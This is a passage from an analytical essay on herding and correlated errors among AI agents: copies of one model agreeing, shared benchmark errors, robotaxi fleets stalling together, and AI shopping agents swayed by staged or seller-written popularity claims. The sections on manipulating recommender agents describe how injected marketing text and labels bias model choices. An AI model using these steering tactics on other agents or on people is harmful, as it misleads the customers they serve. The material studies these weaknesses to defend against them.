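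The paper does contain better evidence of influence. Bajaj and colleagues ran the large Llama model with the roles in all 24 possible orders. According to the appendix, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%, although the main text gives a range of only 14 percentage points. Different approval rates alone wouldn't prove much, because the last agent makes the final decision and a risk manager may simply be stricter than a consumer advocate. But if all four agents nearly always agree whatever the order, a change in the group's decision means that every role has changed its decision. By the appendix figures, this must have happened on at least a fifth of the applications between the orders with the lowest and highest approval rates, and those runs differed only in what each agent had seen from the others.

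The agents influenced one another on a substantial minority of applications, and may have agreed anyway on the rest. This influence may not be a cascade in the strict sense, because the agents all read the same application and had no private signals to disregard. An agent that changes its decision after reading another agent's reasons may also be responding to a good argument. A clearer test would be to plant a wrong first decision and compare how often later agents repeat it with how often they make the same error when deciding alone.

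### Why models copy too much in one experiment and too little in another

These results seem to contradict the trading experiment by Hansen and Lee, in which language models followed others too little. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in both the trading and the letter experiments. As a trader, it never followed the crowd against its own signal when the price moved too little, even when doing so would have been profitable. In the letter experiments, it followed the majority strongly enough for a thousand agents to coordinate. A fixed tendency to conform or not can't explain both results, so the tasks must matter.

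| Task | What the agent has besides the crowd | Right answer | What the models mostly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | A signal with a stated accuracy of 70% | Yes | Relied on their own signal |
| Songs | A persona, titles and four sets of lyrics | No | Followed the counts |
| Random letters | Nothing | No | Followed the majority |
| Opinion pairs | A leaning from training | Usually a matter of values | Followed the majority unless their leaning was strong |

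One difference is which evidence comes as a number. A trader's prompt gives the accuracy of the trader's own signal, but the model must infer what other people's trades mean. In the song experiment, the only number is the recommendation count, and the agent has no comparable figure for its own taste. Models may rely most on the evidence that is easiest to use. This can't be the full explanation, because in the legal task in *Disentangling the Drivers*, models gave others too much weight even though the prompt stated everyone's accuracy.

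Other agents' choices also matter differently for taste than for fact. A song's popularity can itself be a reason to recommend it, whereas another trader's purchase is only a clue to what the asset is worth. A model that follows the crowd on songs but not on assets may be responding to this difference, though it would still be wrong to ignore informative trades.

Feedback adds a third difference, because it changes what counts as copying too much. The agent described earlier sees 60 of 100 others choose A and chooses A itself 69% of the time. If the question has a right answer and each of the 100 chose independently, with a 55% chance of being right, the odds in favour of A are about 55 to 1 and the agent should always choose it. A test of single decisions would correctly find that this agent follows others too little. But if a whole population behaves this way and its members keep watching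 one another, even a 60 to 40 lead that arose by chance grows to 98%, and a test of the population would correctly find herding.

Feedback alone can't explain the contrast, since the traders also saw others' earlier trades. Feedback can only amplify copying that has already started, and traders that nearly always follow their own signals copy very little.

These experiments directly tested only some of the possible explanations. Hashemi and colleagues held the songs and models fixed and compared hidden counts, visible counts and ranking by count. The opinion pairs varied how strongly the agents already leaned under one prompt, and strong leanings protected groups from the majority's influence. None of the experiments replaced a stated signal with a vague one, or a matter of taste with a matter of fact, while keeping everything else the same. The song experiment could be adapted to do this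 by replacing the songs with software packages that either work or don't. Each agent would get a private test result, but only agents in half the worlds would be told how accurate the tests are. Additional worlds with fixed counts copied from an earlier run would show how much of the herding depends on feedback.

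## Why agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence

Agents that run the same model can agree without influencing one another. The four loan assessors studied by Bajaj and colleagues may often have agreed in this way. Their shared decision may be little better evidence of the right answer than one assessor's decision alone.

Suppose ten AI agents, each right 80% of the time, all endorse a claim that was initially as likely to be true as false. If their errors are independent, each endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so ten endorsements raise the odds to 4^10, or about a million to one.

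Now add a 50% chance that all ten share one judgement, for example because they are copies. The probabilities that all ten endorse the claim are:

if it is true: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8^10 = 0.454

if it is false: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2^10 = 0.100

The odds are now about 4.5 to 1, barely more than the 4 to 1 from one agent. Ten independent agents would all be wrong about once in ten million cases, so nearly all the risk that ten agreeing agents are wrong comes from the possibility that they share a judgement. Even a 1% chance of a shared judgement would reduce the odds from a million to 1 to about 57 to 1.

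Unanimity is a sign that the agents share a judgement. After ten endorsements, the probability that they do rises from 50% to 90%. Adding agents can therefore weaken the evidence. Three unanimous agents would give odds of 6.3 to 1 that the claim is true, while a hundred would give 4 to 1. If nine agents endorsed the claim and one rejected it, they could not all share one judgement. If the only alternative were that all ten judged independently, the odds would be about 65,000 to 1. But the nine might be copies of one model and the tenth a different model, in which case there would be only two judgements, and they would cancel out.

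### The effective number of observers

The effective number of observers is the number of independent observers who would be as informative as a given group of correlated ones. For n agents it is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between two agents' errors over a set of questions, averaged over all pairs of agents. It is 0 if one agent's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 if the agents always make the same errors.

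The formula comes from averaging estimates. If each estimate has error variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. If the errors have pairwise correlation ρ, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, the same as for the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates.

| ρ | 3 agents count as | 10 agents | 30 agents | Any number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 30 | No limit |
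| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last column is 1/ρ. A group with a correlation of 0.5 never counts as more than two observers, however large it gets.

The effective number describes how precise an average is, so using it to count votes can mislead. The ten agents in the example, with a ρ of 0.5, count as 1.8 observers. Multiplying the odds by 4 for each of those 1.8 observers would give about 12 to 1, but the correct figure after a unanimous endorsement is 4.5 to 1. The same ρ can describe agents whose judgements overlap a little on every question or completely on some questions, and unanimity is stronger evidence in one case than in the other.

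### How similar the errors are

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured ρ using 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people could know exactly. Fifteen open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters each answered every question about 350 times, before the agents had any contact with one another. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and split each error into a part shared by all of that model's answers to the question and a part specific to that answer.

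For a typical model, error shared across its answers accounted for about 91% of the variation in its errors. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty of them count as only 1.10 independent answers. Averaging the answers of thirty agents reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The error would have fallen by 74% to 79% if the answers had been scattered evenly around the truth.

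Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but did not change the error the agents shared. Their convergence was therefore not a good reason to become more confident in the answers.

Answers from different models were somewhat less correlated, at 0.591, so one answer from each of thirty different models would count as 1.65 independent answers. The models tested were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger systems.

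Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared many more models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong options at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others to almost anyone, so even unrelated models would be expected to agree more often than random choice predicts.

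Models from the same company made more similar errors, but models from different companies can also share errors. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An observer who relied on company names would have wrongly treated the two models' errors as independent.

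More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This does not make them worse sources, as a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p1 and p2, the probability that both accept the same false claim is:

p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

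If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, both will accept the same false claim 7.2% of the time. For two better models that each accept 5%, with a ρ of 0.8, this happens only about 4% of the time. But the better models are worse at catching each other's mistakes, because when one accepts a false claim, the other also accepts it 81% of the time, compared with 36% for the weaker pair.

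Models can also agree because they make the same errors. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies. The models come from three different developers, and Zhang asked each one separately. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Their errors correlated at 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to only 1.03 independent ones. Their majority call was right 59.9% of the time, whereas the majority call of three independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

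If three models nearly always output "buy", their errors must nearly always coincide, whatever the reason for each call. The correlation therefore mostly reflects how rarely they output anything else. Their unanimous "buy" calls were still right 7 to 9 percentage points more often than the stocks rose overall. Almost every joint call was a "buy", so much of that information probably came from the days when at least one model made no call. The record covers one group of stocks over nine months, so the advantage may not last.

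### When a vote does worse than one model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but the best model is a demanding benchmark. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the vote beat 11 of them. It fell short of the best model partly because it gave the weakest models, which were right less than 60% of the time, the same weight as the strongest. Shared errors still made the vote much less accurate, since 15 independent models that were each 75% accurate would have produced a correct majority about 98% of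 the time.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Random guessing among four options would produce a slightly higher figure, 98.7%, so the result is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group collectively knew the answer.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models may fail on the same questions because the questions are hard or the official answers are wrong. Both happened in the Colombian test. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a resolution that the prompt did not include, another depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Such questions make models look more alike than they would on fair questions. However, only 27 of the 305 questions were answered incorrectly by at least 12 of the 15 models.

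If the answer key is wrong and the models are right, their agreement is better evidence than the measured correlation suggests. Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible mistakes in the answer key for 5.5% of their questions. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to identify some shared errors without an answer key. They showed models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share at least one error. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and these contradictions were enough to prove at least 11% false. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

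The objection about hard questions is more complicated, because questions can be hard in different ways. The following table compares two invented sets of questions that agents answer correctly 80% of the time overall. Within each type of question, their errors are independent.

| Questions | How often each agent is right | Odds after ten endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Half easy, half hard | 96% on easy ones, 64% on hard ones | About 18,500 to 1 |
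| Seven in eight ordinary, one in eight misleading | 90% on ordinary ones, 10% on misleading ones | 7 to 1 |

Agents tend to disagree when a question is merely hard, so unanimity remains strong evidence there, but they tend to agree on the wrong answer when a question is misleading. If ten agents endorse a claim, either the claim is true or the question is misleading, and the odds that the claim is true stay at 7 to 1 however many more agents endorse it.

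An observer usually can't tell whether copies share an error because the question was badly worded or because their training left the same gap, and for its purposes the copies are equally wrong either way. The cause matters more to the people who build the models or write the questions, because they need to know what to fix. The cause also limits which other questions a measured ρ applies to. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.733 between answers from the same model on questions about how many objects a container holds, but the estimate is rough because there were only 15 questions.

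### Observation and judgement

In these tests, all the copies answered from the same prompt, whereas deployed copies often see different things. A self-driving car that has rounded a bend can usefully report an object in the lane to a car behind it that runs the same software. But if both cars' software classifies the object as a harmless plastic bag, their agreement counts as one judgement.

A copy that has seen different evidence can therefore add useful information, but it is a poor check on how to interpret that evidence. For example, suppose copies of a model run tests on a software package and read the logs. Each test's log points to the right conclusion 90% of the time, independently of the others. There is also a 5% chance that the model misreads this kind of log, in which case every copy draws the opposite conclusion from the one its log supports.

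| Who reports that the package is faulty | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| One copy | 6.1 |
| Ten copies that read the same log | 6.1 |
| Three copies with a log each | 18.5 |
| Ten copies with a log each | 19 |
| Those ten copies and a different model that reads all ten logs | About 360 |

New logs help at first, but the likelihood ratio can't exceed 0.95/0.05, or 19, because more copies can't reduce the 5% chance that they all misread the logs. A different model reading the existing logs adds much more, provided its own 5% chance of misreading them is independent.

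### Followers who would have agreed anyway

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman (2001) asks the same question about human experts. He considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and calls these followers the guru's "clones". He argues that their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

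His argument uses Bayes' rule. If X and Y both endorse a claim, the likelihood ratio is the product of two fractions:

P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)

P(Y endorses | X endorses, true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, false)

A blind follower always endorses what X endorses, so the second fraction is 1/1. If Y goes along with X only 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, the fraction is still 1. This is why the second braking car in the same lane added no evidence. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector" and notes that X and Y may both be reflecting a third party.

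Y's agreement with X counts as evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached the belief separately, as an independent eyewitness does, or Y may have listened to X's reasons, looked for objections and found none that held up.

In 2013, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey challenged the principle that dependent opinions add nothing. Barnett (2019) sets out and answers her argument in *Belief Dependence*. Lackey points out that dependence is rarely total, because a sensible person who relies on a source also assesses it. In Barnett's example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. His agreement adds some support if he checked her working, or even if he only made sure that she was good at logic. If he copied blindly, Lackey accepts that his agreement adds nothing, but she attributes this to his irrationality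 and sees no need for a special principle about dependence.

Much of this is compatible with Goldman, since a follower who checks is no longer a non-discriminating reflector. Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational or copies anyone else. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people judge it by how chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. If Dawn says that a particular chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, the chicken is still about equally likely to be either, because the millions are all reporting the result of one method.

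Copies are more like these millions than like the guru's followers, because each copy may reason carefully and have no contact with the others. Lackey's point also helps less with copies than with people. A copy that reviews another copy's work can catch a slip it would not have made itself, but will probably accept a mistake that both were going to make. In the Fermi experiment, slips specific to one answer accounted for only about 9% of the variation.

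Barnett proposes that one opinion depends completely on another if you could predict the first with certainty from the second. When agreement is very likely but not certain, its value as evidence depends on why it was likely. Two independent eyewitnesses who are each right 99% of the time agree in 98% of cases. Two copies of a model that are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.95, also agree in 98% of cases. Agreement from the second eyewitness multiplies the odds that the first is right by 99, while agreement from the second copy multiplies them by only about 1.03.

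### Whether models trust their own kind too much

Language models sometimes give a peer's answer too much or too little weight because of who the peer is. In one part of their experiment, Soffer and colleagues told each model which family it belonged to and labelled its seven peers, which all gave the wrong answer, as members of that family or as GPT models. The models switched to the wrong answer 16.4% of the time for peers from their own family and 6.9% for GPT peers, compared with 13.3% when there were no labels. The increase for their own family was not statistically significant, although it appeared in ten of the 12 models.

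The difference between 16.4% and 6.9% is hard to justify by the evidence. Seven models from the same family, whether GPT or another, would tend to share errors, so each panel is worth little more than one opinion. If that opinion contradicts the model's own answer and both sources are equally accurate, the two answers are equally likely to be right, whichever family the panel belongs to. If the name "GPT" suggests a stronger model, the others should have followed it more.

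When a panel from another model family confirms a model's answer, that should also be stronger evidence than agreement from the model's own family, because the panel is less likely to have made the same mistake. The experiment did not test this because its panels were always wrong.

Another part of the experiment gives clearer evidence that the labels themselves mattered. Soffer and colleagues assigned models and peers, without explanation, to "Group Blue" or "Group Green", labels that contain no information about accuracy or independence. Models switched 16.4% of the time for peers in their own group and 4.2% of the time for peers in the other.

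The models also followed the majority more often when a peer dissented, though the dissent should have made them doubt the majority. Averaged over all the kinds of label, they followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, and 21.4% of the time when one peer from the other group gave the right answer. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these effects.

The labels named model families, and exact copies would be a different case. If seven exact copies of a model saw the same prompt and outvoted it, the model would have good reason to switch, because its own answer was probably unusual for that model. Switching would make it only as accurate as the model's usual answer.

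### Fleets that stop together

The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software on the same streets, so they can all do the same thing without imitating one another. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for a reply.

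Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller. A help desk that can handle independent requests may be far too small for correlated ones. If 1,000 cars each independently had a 1% chance of asking for help in a given minute, staff would receive about ten requests and almost never more than 20. If a power cut made half the cars ask in the same minute, staff would receive 500.

The cars also affected one another without learning from one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He speculates that the jams may be hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent, because some cars have to move before others can. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. This also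 looks like cars caught in the same situation, and it is not evidence that they imitated one another.

A driver who saw ten Waymos waiting at a dark junction should not have counted them as ten separate judgements that crossing was unsafe. Requests from ten different junctions are more useful, because together they show that the power is out over a wide area, which no single car could tell from one dark light. Waymo planned to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

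The cause is less clear in another case. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a driver's video of 23 Waymos in a line behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. Herger suggests that the van had parked in the lane and that the cars would not cross a double solid line to pass it. If so, each car might have stopped there even if alone, which would make the van and the road markings a common cause. But most of the cars may have been stuck behind the car in front. They could also have taken the other cars' waiting as a sign that the way ahead was blocked, though nothing in Herger's account shows this.

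Waymo could distinguish between these explanations by checking its logs for what each car had detected and whether it had evaluated another route. It could also simulate the scene without the other 22 cars to see whether the remaining one still waited behind the van. Without such evidence, the line of 23 cars may represent only one decision.

### AI wealth managers that sell together

Agents can also act together because they follow the same rule, even if they run different models. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market where AI agents manage money for many clients. The simulation contained no language models. Each agent's opinions were random numbers, partly shared with other agents on the same model and partly shared with all agents. Kohli based the degree of sharing on published measurements and on chatbot providers' market shares, the largest of which was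 80.5%.

At these settings, the agents' opinions were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients the agents served. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would have raised that number only to 3.5, because models from different providers also tended to agree.

In the simulation, the agents' similar opinions mostly led them to move money from one stock to another. The large market-wide falls came instead from automatic risk rules, which made agents sell when prices became volatile or a client's losses passed a limit. These sales pushed prices down further and could trigger the same rules for other clients. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with such agents holding 10% of the market, the fall was about 8.6 percentage points deeper.

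Spreading clients over more providers barely changed the worst agent-driven price falls, but giving agents different risk thresholds, spreading their trades over time and limiting how much they could trade together reduced those falls by 63%. Using more providers did limit the effect of false news reaching one of them. When Kohli fed false bad news to a single provider, prices fell by about 1% if that provider served 80% of the agents and by about 0.2% if it was one of ten equal providers.

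The selling is partly the result of a common cause and partly a chain reaction. Volatile prices trigger many agents at once, and each sale affects the prices that other agents respond to. But no agent takes another's sale as evidence that shares are worth less. Their risk rules would make them sell even if they learned that the first sellers had been guessing. Someone who sees a million of these agents sell learns that a threshold was crossed, which the prices already showed.

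## Popularity signals that are staged or steered

A seller gains when shoppers copy other shoppers, so it has a reason to make its product look popular whether or not the product is good. The drivers in the lane example have no such reason to mislead, because they gain nothing if the self-driving car follows them.

Suppose an AI shopping agent sees a kettle with thousands of recorded sales. If 60% of good kettles and 5% of bad ones sell that well, the sales figure has a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of the kettle being good. If 30% of sellers fake such a figure, whatever the quality of their kettles, it appears on 72% of good kettles (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6) and 33.5% of bad ones (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), and the ratio falls to about 2.1. If every seller faked it, the ratio would be 1.

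How many sellers fake a signal depends on what faking it costs them. An action is strong evidence for a claim only if, were the claim false, the actor would lose more by acting than they would gain from being copied. A promise of free returns meets this condition well. It costs a seller of good kettles little, because few customers return them, but it could ruin a seller of bad ones.

### Purchases, ratings and cheap accounts

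The table applies this test to three signs of popularity.

| Signal | Cost to an ordinary customer if the kettle is bad | Cost to a seller who stages it |
|---|---|---|
| A purchase | The price of the kettle | Platform fees and postage, since the seller gets the price back |
| A star rating | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, or the cost of a staged purchase if only buyers can rate |
| An endorsement from a cheap account | Almost nothing | The cost of opening an account |

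A purchase is the most expensive of the three to fake, but it shows only what the customer expected before using the kettle. An honest rating reflects the experience of using it. A second purchase by the same customer has both advantages, because she has used the kettle and is paying for it again.

Cheap accounts also let one party pose as a crowd. Suppose that twenty accounts review a software package and all of them endorse it. If honest reviewers endorse a sound package two thirds of the time and a faulty one a third of the time, twenty independent endorsements have a likelihood ratio of about a million. Now add a 1% chance that one party runs all twenty accounts and would endorse the package in any case. The probabilities of twenty endorsements are:

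if it is sound: 0.99 × (2/3)^20 + 0.01 = 0.0103

if it is faulty: 0.99 × (1/3)^20 + 0.01 = 0.0100

The ratio is now only 1.03. With the same figures, it would be about 10 for five unanimous endorsements and 2.7 for ten. Unanimity is a sign of a single source, as it is with copies of a model. Agreeing copies still provide about as much evidence as one agent, but a fake crowd provides none, because its verdict doesn't depend on the package. A few bad reviews don't prove that a crowd is real, since whoever runs the accounts can write those too.

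A single vote may be enough to influence people. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news website where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of about 100,000 new comments a single upvote, gave others a single downvote, and left the rest alone. Because the votes were assigned at random, they contained no information about the comments. Yet the first reader to see a comment with an added upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Added downvotes attracted more downvotes, but readers also corrected them with upvotes, and final scores hardly changed. The upvote effect appeared for some subjects, such as politics and business, but not for others, such as economics.

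### What AI shopping agents respond to

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to measure what influences AI shopping agents. Each page showed eight products of one type, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four. The researchers asked the agent to choose a good one for a typical person. They generated 500 versions of the page for each product type by shuffling the products, varying their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly adding labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" (the platform's own recommendation).

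The table shows the estimated effect of each change on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The row for reviews is calculated from the study's estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
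| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The directions of these effects are reasonable by the cost test, because a seller can't award itself the platform's recommendation, while a "Sponsored" label shows only that the seller paid for the placement. It is harder to judge whether the effects are too large. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the labels had no value as evidence in this shop, but the agents had no way to know that.

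Position is harder to defend as evidence. By the study's estimates, if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Adding an instruction to prioritise price greatly reduced the influence of "Overall Pick", but some position bias remained.

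Allouah and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025 and still found that agents favoured products with platform endorsements, penalised sponsored ones and had strong position biases. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same pattern in a poster on the project that includes newer models, among them Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview.

### Popularity claims that sellers write themselves

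A seller's claim in its own description that a product is popular is weaker evidence than a platform's label. Unless somebody punishes false claims, a seller of bad products can make one as easily as anyone else.

Language models often respond to such claims anyway. Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beware*, gave six models a list of ten invented coffee machines and asked for suggestions, repeating each test 100 times. In one test, marketing experts added a sentence to one machine's description, such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!" This raised the machine's recommendation rate by an average of 22 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. These averages include only the machines with a statistically significant change, between six and ten of the ten, so they probably overstate the typical effect.

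Descriptions that claimed scarcity or exclusivity generally made models recommend a product less, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result. Claims of popularity had less effect and influenced fewer products in tests with real laptops from Amazon, which had longer descriptions. Neither a prompt telling the models to concentrate on product features nor Claude 3.7's reasoning mode removed the effect.

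In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much more a model would let a customer pay because of a popularity claim. They showed it two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with a strong popularity claim, but it did the same for a product with a neutral factual sentence, so a comparison at equal prices would have missed the difference between the two sentences. The neutral sentence offset a price premium of about 2%, while the popularity claim offset about 13%, or $17 on a $130 product.

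| Claim added to the description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |

A seller can write 100,000 as easily as 1,000, yet the stronger claim offset a much higher price. The wording also changed, so the number may not be the whole cause. The prompt gave the models no reason to doubt the claims. A model with a low premium may be very sensitive to price rather than distrustful of the seller. Most of the models studied are no longer current.

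Some agents have resisted false claims in a more realistic setting. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, message the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. In one experiment, a business falsely claimed to have 50,000 satisfied customers or to have won awards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. Two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid the dishonest business more often, and GPT-4o was also vulnerable.

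The stronger models may be better at recognising advertising, but their task also gave them specific criteria, because each customer wanted particular items and amenities at the lowest price. The coffee-machine prompt set no such requirements. When Filandrianos and colleagues added a requirement such as a maximum price, models tended to sort the products by that requirement alone. Precise instructions from the customer may therefore be a better defence than a general warning about bias.

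Newer models can still be misled when quality is a matter of judgement. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested models on reviewing academic papers and found that adding a prestigious affiliation, such as MIT, reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by up to 32.5%.

Genuine sales can mislead too. The agents in the Microsoft market accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. A business that replied quickly would therefore build a strong sales record even if its offers were no better than its competitors'. Similarly, the position bias in the mock shop could make a product popular because the platform listed it in the top row. Later shoppers who relied on the sales count would be learning mostly about reply times or the platform's layout.

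### Steering a crowd of real customers

A platform can also influence what a crowd does by controlling how much each customer knows. Arghal and colleagues model this with a planner, such as a recommendation system. As in the cascade model, customers decide in turn whether to go to a restaurant that is either good or bad, but here the planner supplies their private signals. The planner cannot lie, and it doesn't know whether the restaurant is good. It can only choose how accurate each signal is, and it incurs a penalty for changing the accuracy from its usual level.

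This is enough to start or prevent an information cascade, because a customer ignores her own signal when the public belief is stronger than her signal. Suppose the public belief is 60% that the restaurant is good, and signals are normally right two thirds of the time. Without interference, customers follow their own signals until a cascade starts. They end up going to the restaurant 69% of the time and making the wrong choice 26% of the time.

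Now suppose the restaurant pays the planner to bring in customers. The planner cuts the accuracy of the signals to 59%, so no signal can outweigh the public belief. Every customer goes to the restaurant, and their choices reveal nothing. The public belief stays at 60%, so there is a 40% chance they are all going to a bad restaurant. If it is bad, the planner has raised the chance that the crowd settles on it from 43% to 100%.

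Customers in the model can see that the planner has reduced the accuracy, but its decision is not evidence that the restaurant is bad, because the planner knows no more about the restaurant than they do.

A planner that wants customers to choose well uses the same power differently. When the public belief is close to even and the cost is low enough, the planner gives one customer a perfect signal, and her choice reveals the truth to everyone after her. When the belief is somewhat stronger, the planner may pay for just enough accuracy to keep the next choice informative. In the software example, where two adoptions started a cascade, raising the accuracy of the next agent's test from 67% to just over 71% would make its choice depend on the test again. When the belief is very strong, the planner stops paying, which can leave the group in a wrong cascade.

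A planner that only wants to fill the restaurant can sometimes also help the group. If customers have started to avoid the restaurant, the planner may pay for signals accurate enough to affect their choices, because better information might bring them back. This could rescue a good restaurant from a mistaken cascade. The planner's interests also match the customers' whenever the restaurant is good. The conflict is most serious when the restaurant is bad and public opinion is close to a cascade in its favour, because the planner gains by hiding the information that would correct the mistake.

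Arghal and colleagues also had language models play both the planner and the customers, who were deciding whether to buy a car. For most levels of public belief, the model planner's choices were within 10% of the calculated optimum. When the car was bad and the planner wanted people to buy it, customers' welfare was 40% to 50% lower than with no planner. The model customers gave too much weight to signals that contradicted their beliefs, so it took a stronger public belief to lock them into a cascade. The model planner seemed to adapt by continuing to invest where the calculated policy would have stopped.

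Every customer in this crowd is real and nobody has lied to them, so records of where each endorsement came from would not reveal the steering. To avoid being steered, customers would need information the planner doesn't control, such as an account from someone who has eaten at the restaurant.

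## Ways to keep group behaviour informative

The planner in the restaurant example steered a crowd by controlling how much each customer knew. Whoever runs a group of AI agents can use similar control to keep the agents' choices informative, because their software determines what each agent sees and when. They can also change what agents tell one another, how the group combines their answers, or how readily a model conforms to its peers.

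### Hiding early choices

An information cascade can't start among agents that don't see one another's choices. Sgroi (2000), in *Theories of Learning in Economics*, calculated how many agents a planner should isolate this way. With the same rules and test accuracy as in the software example, the best plan for 100 agents has 22 of them choose first, each knowing only its own test result. The other 78 then choose one after another, each seeing every earlier choice.

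The 22 early choices are as informative as 22 published test results, so the later agents are right about 95% of the time. About 89 of the 100 agents choose correctly, compared with about 71 if all 100 chose in sequence and about 67 if none saw another's choice.

The early agents are at a disadvantage, since each is right 67% of the time but would have been right 95% of the time if it could have waited. They lose at most about five percentage points compared with an ordinary sequence, where watching others helps little. A company that owns all 100 agents should accept this loss, but if the agents had different owners, every owner would want its agent to be among the 78 that decide later.

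The best number of early agents grows more slowly than the group, and it falls as tests become more accurate:

| Accuracy of each test | Early agents in a group of 50 | Early agents in a group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 20 | 38 |
| 67% | 14 | 22 |
| 80% | 10 | 12 |
| 99% | 4 | 6 |

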